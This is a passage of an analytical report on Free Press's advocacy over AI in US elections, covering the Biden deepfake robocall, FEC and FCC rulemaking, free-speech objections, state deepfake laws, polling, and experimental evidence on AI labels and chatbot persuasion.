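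Kramer said he would pay neither the FCC nor the three voters, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). All three had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, so the case produced no evidence about how many voters the call fooled.

### What Free Press said, and what it asked of lawmakers

Free Press appears to have issued no statement of its own on the robocall. A coalition letter to platforms that it signed cites the case, but its own main statements on AI and elections in the following month do not. These include its release on the AI Elections Accord, Timothy Karr's CNN article, and his fundraising email, *Big Tech's toothless agreement* (Karr, 2024). Karr instead used a deepfake from the 2023 Chicago mayoral race as his example. Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, gave the well-known warning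 that "the political deepfake moment is here" in the group's *New Hampshire Deepfake of Biden Shows Danger of AI in Elections*.

Free Press mostly wanted lawmakers to require disclosure by platforms. Karr asked for laws that would make companies report regularly on the AI tools they use to vet and moderate content, and explain how they decide to take down questionable political ads. He complained that Congress had produced dozens of bills but no floor votes. He credited only one agency with filling the gap, the Federal Trade Commission, which had just proposed a rule against using AI to impersonate people. He did not mention the FCC, although it had ruled on cloned voices two weeks earlier.

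Nora Benavidez had given Canadian MPs a longer list of requests in December 2023, which openparliament.ca reproduces. She wanted platforms to report on which content spreads furthest, the results of their AI decision-making tools, and the visibility and removal of political ads, and to make those reports available in every language. Her other requests included limits on the data companies collect, a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and a right for individuals to sue over misuse of their data.

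These requests would have helped outsiders check whether platforms enforced their policies, though they would not have stopped a robocall. They also carry a legal risk, because in September 2024 a federal appeals court found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as disinformation. A law that required platforms to report only numbers and procedures would be easier to defend.

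### The FEC petition and the FCC proposal

Two federal agencies considered rules for political ads themselves. One was the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance and the disclaimers on campaign ads. Federal law already forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to say that a deceptive deepfake does this, because it attributes one candidate's words to another. Inside Political Law (2024) reports that the commissioners deadlocked on a first request, then voted unanimously in August 2023 to invite comments.

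The request was narrow. Public Citizen's Craig Holman conceded to OpenSecrets, in an article carried by Truthout, that the FEC had no authority over some AI content in political ads. A candidate could still use AI in ads that deceived nobody, and the provision would generally not cover a deepfake by someone unconnected to a campaign. Even whether it covered Kramer would have been arguable, because he worked for Phillips but said he had acted alone.

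The FCC's plan covered far more content, but in fewer places. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel announced it in May 2024, and the commissioners voted in July to propose it formally. *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) proposed requiring television and radio stations to ask each political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would announce this on air and record it in its political file, an online public record of political ads. Cable and satellite services would have similar duties, and the plan would not ban any ads.

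The proposal left out social media and streaming video because the FCC has no authority over them. The same ad could therefore carry a notice on a local television station and none on YouTube. Swenson (2024) was headlined *FCC introduces effectively toothless proposal that would regulate AI everywhere except streaming*. The proposal also relied on advertisers to answer honestly.

Three Senate bills, all sponsored by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have filled some of these gaps. Public Citizen's *More Than 50 Groups Call for Movement on Political Deepfake Bills* summarises them. The table lists them alongside the two agency proposals.

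| Proposal | What it would do | Online ads | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEC petition | Treat deceptive deepfakes by candidates or their agents as fraudulent misrepresentation | Covered | No new rule; an interpretation of the existing law |
| FCC proposal | Require on-air and written notice of AI content | Not covered | No final rule before the election |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban intentionally deceptive deepfakes in election ads | Covered | Did not pass in that Congress |
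| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require disclosure of AI content in campaign ads | Covered | Did not pass in that Congress |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Encourage guidance on AI for election officials | Not about ads | Did not pass in that Congress |

In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule. It said the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses, and that the agency would judge cases one by one. Public Citizen got part of the principle it wanted, but not a definition that campaigns could follow in advance. Enforcement also became harder because the FEC needs four commissioners to act on a case and had fewer than that in May 2025.

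The FCC was still working on its rules when Trump won the election. In January 2025 Trump made Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, chairman. By December 2025 the agency had shown signs of moving towards looser regulation, Insurance Journal reported.

Free Press seems to have filed no comments of its own in either proceeding. It is not listed as a signer of two coalition filings that supported the FCC's plan, one of them from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2024), or of a letter that Verified Voting published in support of the Senate bills. This does not show that it opposed the plan or the bills. Free Press had focused on platforms, which the FCC's plan could not cover.

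### Which agency had authority

In a letter to Rosenworcel quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman of the FEC, argued that the FEC had exclusive jurisdiction and that the FCC "lacks legal authority" to impose conflicting disclaimers only on political communications. There is a practical case for this view. Congress made one agency responsible for deciding what campaigns must disclose, and divided its six seats so that neither party can write the rules by itself, whereas the FCC has a partisan majority. A campaign that followed the FEC's rules could face additional requirements from the FCC months before a vote.

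The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, replied that the FEC's authority covers the disclaimers required by campaign-finance law and does not prevent the FCC from adopting others. The FCC called its plan a complement to the FEC's work. FCC rules already required broadcasters to identify ad sponsors and keep political files. The think tank's reply seems sound on the overlap between the agencies, but it leaves open whether communications law lets the FCC require a notice about how an ad was made, as well as who paid for it. No court settled the question, because the FCC did not adopt a final rule that anyone could challenge.

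Carr (2024) also alleged partisanship in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, tying the proposal to an effort by the Democratic National Committee and objecting to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour". His complaint about the timing was fair, though supporters could point out that the rule would have applied to both parties' ads. Carr opposed regulating political advertising, but he had voted for the robocall ruling and for the proposed fine against Kramer over the fraudulent call.

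### The free-speech objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argued that a rule singling out political ads must pass heightened scrutiny, which requires the government to have a strong reason and a rule that closely fits it. FIRE (2024) accused the FCC of preparing for a "regulatory land rush" in the wrong place. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), which opposes many restrictions on political spending and speech, also asked the agency to drop the plan.

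Their most persuasive argument is that the FCC's draft definition was too broad. It covered computer-generated images, audio or video that depict a person or an event, whether or not they mislead anyone. A candidate who used a synthetic narrator to read an accurate script would have to carry the same notice as one who fabricated an opponent's confession. Viewers might reasonably take the notice as a warning and distrust the honest ad. Because a misleading ad edited by conventional means would not need a notice, the rule would also be poorly suited to preventing deception, if that is the government's interest.

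Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer then at TechFreedom, testified to the Senate that fears about online political spending had once led to attempts to regulate even individual bloggers. The comparison is a useful caution about rules written in alarm, although a blogger giving an opinion is quite different from a campaign forging an opponent's voice.

Supporters answered that a disclosure rule stops nobody from speaking. The Supreme Court had accepted a version of that argument in *Citizens United* (2010), which struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclaimers that tell viewers who is behind an ad. A notice about AI is harder to defend because it describes the ad's content and may make viewers suspicious of it. Some supporters framed the need more narrowly than the FCC had. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Bergmayer and Garcia (2024) called for mandatory disclosure of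 "potentially deceptive" AI content. Public Citizen strongly supported the rule but suggested refinements.

That narrower version, confined to realistic fakes of real people, would have met much of the objection. It would have exempted the synthetic narrator and still covered the forged confession. There was also a good deal of common ground, since the political consultants' trade association, the AAPC, had condemned deepfakes in campaigns as early as May 2023, even though it opposed the FCC's rule. The narrower version would not have stopped advertisers from lying to the station.

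### State laws in court

While federal agencies argued over rules, more than a third of states had passed laws on AI in campaigns by July 2024, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. In the March 2026 letter, Senator Warner's office counted this "patchwork of state laws" as a protection alongside the voluntary pledges. That protection is insecure, because House Republicans tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and in December 2025 Trump was considering other ways to press them to stop. Attorneys general from 36 states wrote to Congress to oppose overriding their laws.

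The courts have been a more immediate threat to state laws. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk shared, sued California in September 2024 over two new laws. The first restricted the distribution of deceptive election content, including deepfakes, around elections and required labels on satire. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it within weeks and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. The second required large platforms to remove or label such content. Mendez struck it down, also in August 2025, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

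The second ruling suggests that a state cannot simply turn Free Press's demands, such as labeling AI content and taking down deepfakes, into legal duties for platforms, at least while Section 230 stands. Congress could change that law, but the First Amendment would still limit what replaced it. Therefore, although voluntary pledges were weak, public pressure on the companies was a more realistic strategy than it might seem.

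Minnesota's law has lasted longer. It criminalizes spreading certain deepfakes close to an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal judge to suspend it, but the judge refused in January 2025. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

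## Informing voters, and the evidence on what AI fakes and labels did

Free Press also tried to reach voters and journalists directly. In 2024 it commissioned a national poll on media and technology, and before the election it offered newsrooms guides and training on election falsehoods. Only a small part of this material covered AI.

### The March 2024 poll

BSP Research and the African American Research Collaborative polled 3,000 US adults by phone and online between 1 and 18 March, according to Free Press' *New Public Poll Finds Hunger for Tech and Media Reform* (2024). They first held four focus groups, including one of Black women and one of Spanish-speaking Latinos in California, to help decide what to ask. According to the detailed analysis by González, Turner and colleagues, the pollsters recruited about 750 respondents from each of three groups: Latinos, Black Americans, and Asian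 Americans and Pacific Islanders. A proportional sample of 3,000 would have contained too few Asian Americans to say much about them separately. The pollsters weighted the answers to match Census data so the extra interviews would not distort the national totals.

Free Press' *Public-Opinion Poll*, a summary of the results, gives these main figures:

- 79% were concerned that information they saw online was false, fake or a deliberate attempt to confuse people.
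- 76% were concerned about misinformation on the 2024 presidential election.
- 47% said they often or sometimes came across news stories they believed contained false information.
- 28% felt "very informed" about local elections.

In the poll, 71% also agreed that social-media companies should limit false election information "that could be considered anti-democratic", while 10% disagreed and 19% said it depended. The summary is less reliable on political ads. According to the summary, 58% think companies "should block" ads containing false information or hate. But in the detailed analysis, 58% called it "acceptable" for companies to block ads that break the companies' rules, and 31% did not. People who find it acceptable for a company to block an ad may not want it to do so.

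According to the summary's only line on AI, 81% of respondents had heard of it and over half "think we need more regulation of AI". The line appears among findings on privacy and the price of internet access, without the wording of the poll question. It doesn't show that respondents supported labels or a ban on deepfakes.

These numbers all measure worry and self-reported encounters, not actual exposure. People fooled by a convincing fake will not report having seen one, and those who distrust an accurate story will wrongly report it as misinformation. González and colleagues concluded that people who speak Spanish daily are especially vulnerable to online misinformation, but in the poll 47% of them reported encountering it, compared with 49% of everyone else. They may have seen about as much of it as other people, or they may have seen more but recognised a smaller share of it.

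People also tend to trust their own judgement. *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal, 2024), a report from New York University's Stern business school, describes a survey of 1,104 likely voters in which nearly nine in ten were at least somewhat confident that they could pick out false news. The underlying pattern is what psychologists call the third-person effect, in which people think that media influence others more than themselves.

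Free Press called the worry about election misinformation "more than justified" in *We Asked. You Answered*, its article about the poll, and cited *Democracy Deferred* as proof. But that study graded what companies had promised and did not measure how much false information anyone saw.

### Guides for newsrooms and voters

In September 2024, Free Press launched "Democracy Is ...", an initiative with other civil-society groups to train journalists and help the public flag disinformation. Free Press' *New Initiative 'Democracy Is … ' Engages Communities* lists 15 partners, including Common Cause and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The initiative began with an online rally and continued with panels and webinars, including a discussion of election lies aimed at Latinos and immigrants.

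Free Press' checklist for journalists, *How Newsrooms Can Address Election-Related Disinformation*, mentions AI only in advising reporters to get training in spotting election disinformation, "including deepfakes". The rest of its advice is ordinary newsroom practice: verifying video and audio, setting up a hotline for the public to report rumours, getting to know at least one local election office, and preparing audiences for a slow count. The checklist also links to a database of more than 100 resources on covering elections.

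The fuller guide, *Old & New Lies in 2024*, came out on 24 October, 12 days before the vote and two days after a live training session for newsrooms. Free Press (2024) announced that it sorted election disinformation into five categories:

1. Recycled lies about how to vote.
2. Recycled lies about whether the system is sound.
3. Harassment of election officials and lies about them.
4. New lies about immigrants committing voter fraud.
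5. New lies about last-minute changes to election law.

None of the categories is about AI. In the announcement, Vanessa Maria Graber, who ran Free Press's work with newsrooms, mentioned "AI-powered newsbots" and "deepfake accounts" among the things filling the gap left by the collapse of local news. Sorting falsehoods by what they claim was sensible, because a reporter who knows that non-citizens cannot legally vote in a presidential election can answer the claim whether it appears in a speech, a meme or a cloned voice recording. But the guide came out late for newsrooms that still had to train staff.

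Free Press offered the public a short set of tips. The version for the 2026 midterms, *How to Avoid Spreading Misinformation* (2026), tells readers to pause before sharing, check the dates of articles, run pictures through an image checker, look for varied sources and approach mistaken friends with empathy. The group's *Pledge to Stop Misinformation* presents much the same advice as a checklist, and neither document mentions AI. An image checker that searches for earlier copies works well on an old photograph with a false caption, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find.

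No public figures appear to exist on how many newsrooms or voters used these resources. Free Press's *A View from the Field* (2024) lists events and speakers but not attendance. Without such figures or any test of what readers learned, the guides are better evidence of Free Press's priorities than of its influence.

### The case that AI was the wrong focus

Those priorities were close to the views of some researchers who thought the alarm about AI was misplaced. Barrett and colleagues, who had ranked distribution on social media as a greater threat than creation by AI, also give more direct evidence on staffing than Free Press's total of 40,000 layoffs. Meta had cut its elections team from more than 300 people to 60 by the November 2022 midterms. Meta responded that many employees without "elections" in their job titles still worked on the subject. Elon Musk said X's elections unit was gone.

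The ranking by Barrett and colleagues was a forecast, and they still wanted AI companies to label everything their systems produced and to find better ways to detect deceptive content.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that predictions of AI upending elections were badly exaggerated. They gather counts from several countries of how often AI appeared in false or viral content.

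| What was counted | Share involving AI |
| --- | --- |
| Examples of US election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Content that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9% |

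Researchers who examined Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads also found no widespread use of AI to deceive US voters. The magazine WIRED compiled uses of AI in elections worldwide, and half of them were not deceptive. The News Literacy Project found that the most common trick in the United States was to take a real picture or quotation out of context. According to the International Center for Journalists' *Electoral Disinformation, But No AI Revolution Ahead of the US Election — Yet*, the leading false story of the campaign was that ineligible people were voting. The story did not depend on AI, and Donald Trump and JD Vance repeated it regularly.

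So many low numbers from organisations with different methods and interests are hard to dismiss. But they are shares of items rather than audiences, so the widely seen Kamala Harris parody that Musk shared would count once, the same as a post that hardly anyone saw. Fact-checkers also choose what to check and can't count fakes they fail to recognise. Meta's figure is self-reported and excludes X, where Musk posted the video.

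Messages that reach voters also may not change their votes. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In a larger trial, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and barely affected them. If professional campaigns with large budgets have so little effect, an anonymous fake probably won't have much more.

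The comparison is limited because those experiments tested ordinary campaigning, whereas a convincing recording of a candidate confessing to a crime would seem to give voters important new facts. They also provide little evidence about deception over when and how to vote, such as the Biden robocall, because such deception can work on people who have already made up their minds.

The closest case to the feared scenario happened in Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate apparently discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. The pro-Russian side won. Researchers who studied the episode thought distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explained both the clip's popularity and the result, and nobody has isolated the clip's effect.

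Simon and Altay acknowledge that researchers need "(much) better data". They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. That seems right for national results, but it is less reassuring for a close local race, where a few hundred votes could matter and would not show up in any poll.

### Where Free Press and its critics agree

Free Press shared more of this view than its warnings about AI suggest. In its article on the poll, it blames misinformation on the loss of local newspapers, the 17 discarded platform policies and the layoffs. The article does not mention AI, and its main remedy is public funding for local news. Free Press and Barrett and colleagues also make nearly the same staffing recommendation, to hire many more human moderators.

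Free Press's tone was different when it addressed the technology directly. Jessica González argued in April 2024 that generative AI had "the potential to supercharge hate and lies", as Free Press reported. In his email to supporters after the Munich accord, Karr warned that democracy worldwide "could well hang in the balance" unless companies restored their election teams and enforced rules against "the rampant abuse of AI tools". The low counts for 2024 do not support the word "rampant", at least for elections. González's claim about potential is easier to defend but hard to disprove.

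A deeper disagreement is whether misinformation has the power that Free Press attributes to it. Simon and Altay think demand for misinformation matters more than supply. In their account, most people see little false content, and those who see a lot have usually looked for it because it suits what they already believe. If they are right, the case is weaker for both rebuilding moderation teams and making special rules on AI, and their account also counts against the argument of Barrett and colleagues.

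Free Press can reasonably answer that a small group of committed believers can do harm without changing anyone's vote. Barrett and colleagues report that election workers resigned "in droves" after threats and harassment, and they trace the Capitol riot of January 2021 partly to claims that spread on social media. Neither depended on persuading the median voter. Simon and Altay themselves list the intimidation of election officials among the threats that talk of AI can distract from.

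### What labels do

Companies accepted labels more readily than Free Press's other AI demands, and researchers have since tested labels. In the largest test, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social-media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Some saw the post with no label, and others saw it with one of several warnings. Participants first said how likely they were to share or like the post, then did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

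Labels of every kind reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. These are small effects. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% to 60% of people who saw no label would believe the claim more strongly than the average person who saw one, compared with 50% if labels had no effect.

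The effect of a label depended partly on its wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label cut belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was made by AI and could mislead people cut belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to share or like the post. So the plain disclosure that Free Press asked for was among the weaker labels. A stronger warning requires someone to decide that the image is misleading, which again depends on staffing.

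All the images in those experiments were deceptive, so they could not measure how labelling affects trust in true content. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan examined part of that question in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label. The labels reduced by about 0.27 standard deviations the belief that the events in those images had happened, and raised belief in the images without labels by about a fifth as much.

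That side effect helps real photographs but harms viewers who see an unlabelled fake. If it applies equally to real photographs and unlabelled fakes, and if the ratio holds outside the experiment, labelling would do more harm than good on fakes once a platform missed more than five for each one it caught. No platform has published figures that would show whether it misses that many. The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and well educated, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The risk still matters for Free Press's demand, because the worst fakes are the most likely to go unlabelled.

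Labels can also reduce trust in accurate material. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct science information seem less credible. Altay and Gilardi had found the same effect for accurate news headlines, which Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute partly to readers assuming that AI did all the work. These findings support the objection that a broad labelling rule would penalise honest ads. Labels also add to an existing bias against true news. A review of studies with more than 194,000 participants, cited by Simon and Altay, found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to err by disbelieving true news.

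Suspicion of AI can hurt publishers even when they use real photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. The researchers assigned the pictures at random but could not control what people believed about them, so some of the difference may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

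Platforms' actual labels may be weaker than the ones in these studies. Meta described a "Made with AI" label to Free Press's coalition in 2024, but has since replaced it with a vaguer "AI info" tag that links to further details.

### Persuasion by chatbot and the 2026 midterms

In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, labeling written political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). The contrast with the image experiments makes sense because a fake photograph persuades by seeming to prove that something happened, and a label removes some of that proof. An argument's reasons do not depend on who or what wrote them, so readers can accept them even when they know a machine did.

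Conversation with a chatbot may be more persuasive than a single message. Simon and Altay review studies in which talking to a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about vaccines and changed views on climate. They doubt that such conversations will soon sway elections, because the models were no more persuasive than the best existing messages and the participants were paid. The models also seemed to persuade mainly by supplying facts. In one study, a chatbot that weakened belief in false conspiracies did not weaken belief in a real one, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Simon and Altay concede, however, that a model can also select true facts to support a dubious conclusion.

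Getting people to listen is probably becoming easier. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, says in AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* that search results now show AI answers above the link to a voter's local election office. She worries more about errors there than about persuasion, because chatbots handle general questions better than local ones such as where to vote. Labels and bans on deepfakes would not help with errors or persuasion by chatbots. Free Press's request that companies set election rules for their AI products comes closer to addressing them.

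Deepfakes also became an ordinary campaign tool in the 2026 midterms. Besides the Republican senatorial committee's videos, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released an attack ad with a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. According to AARP, the fake Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" rewritten to mock his views on transgender rights. Few viewers would mistake this for real footage, so a label would add little. The ad resembles the ridicule and emotional appeals that Simon and Altay found to be common uses of AI in 2024. Free Press's original demand, a ban on deepfakes in political ads, would have covered it wherever Citizens for Sanity paid a platform to run it, but a ban on only misleading deepfakes probably would not have.

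The better chatbots and more realistic video of 2026 make 2024 a poorer guide to future elections, but they do not change the assessment of 2024 itself, when researchers found few fakes. The Talarico ad is not evidence that deepfakes move votes. Some of the fakes counted in 2024 were crude. AARP reports that the old giveaways, such as a sixth finger, have largely disappeared, so fact-checkers will miss more fakes and a low count will be weaker evidence that fakes are rare. The most quoted number, Meta's figure of under 1%, was a share of fact-checks, and it is no longer available in the same form for the United States because Meta has ended its fact-checking programme there.
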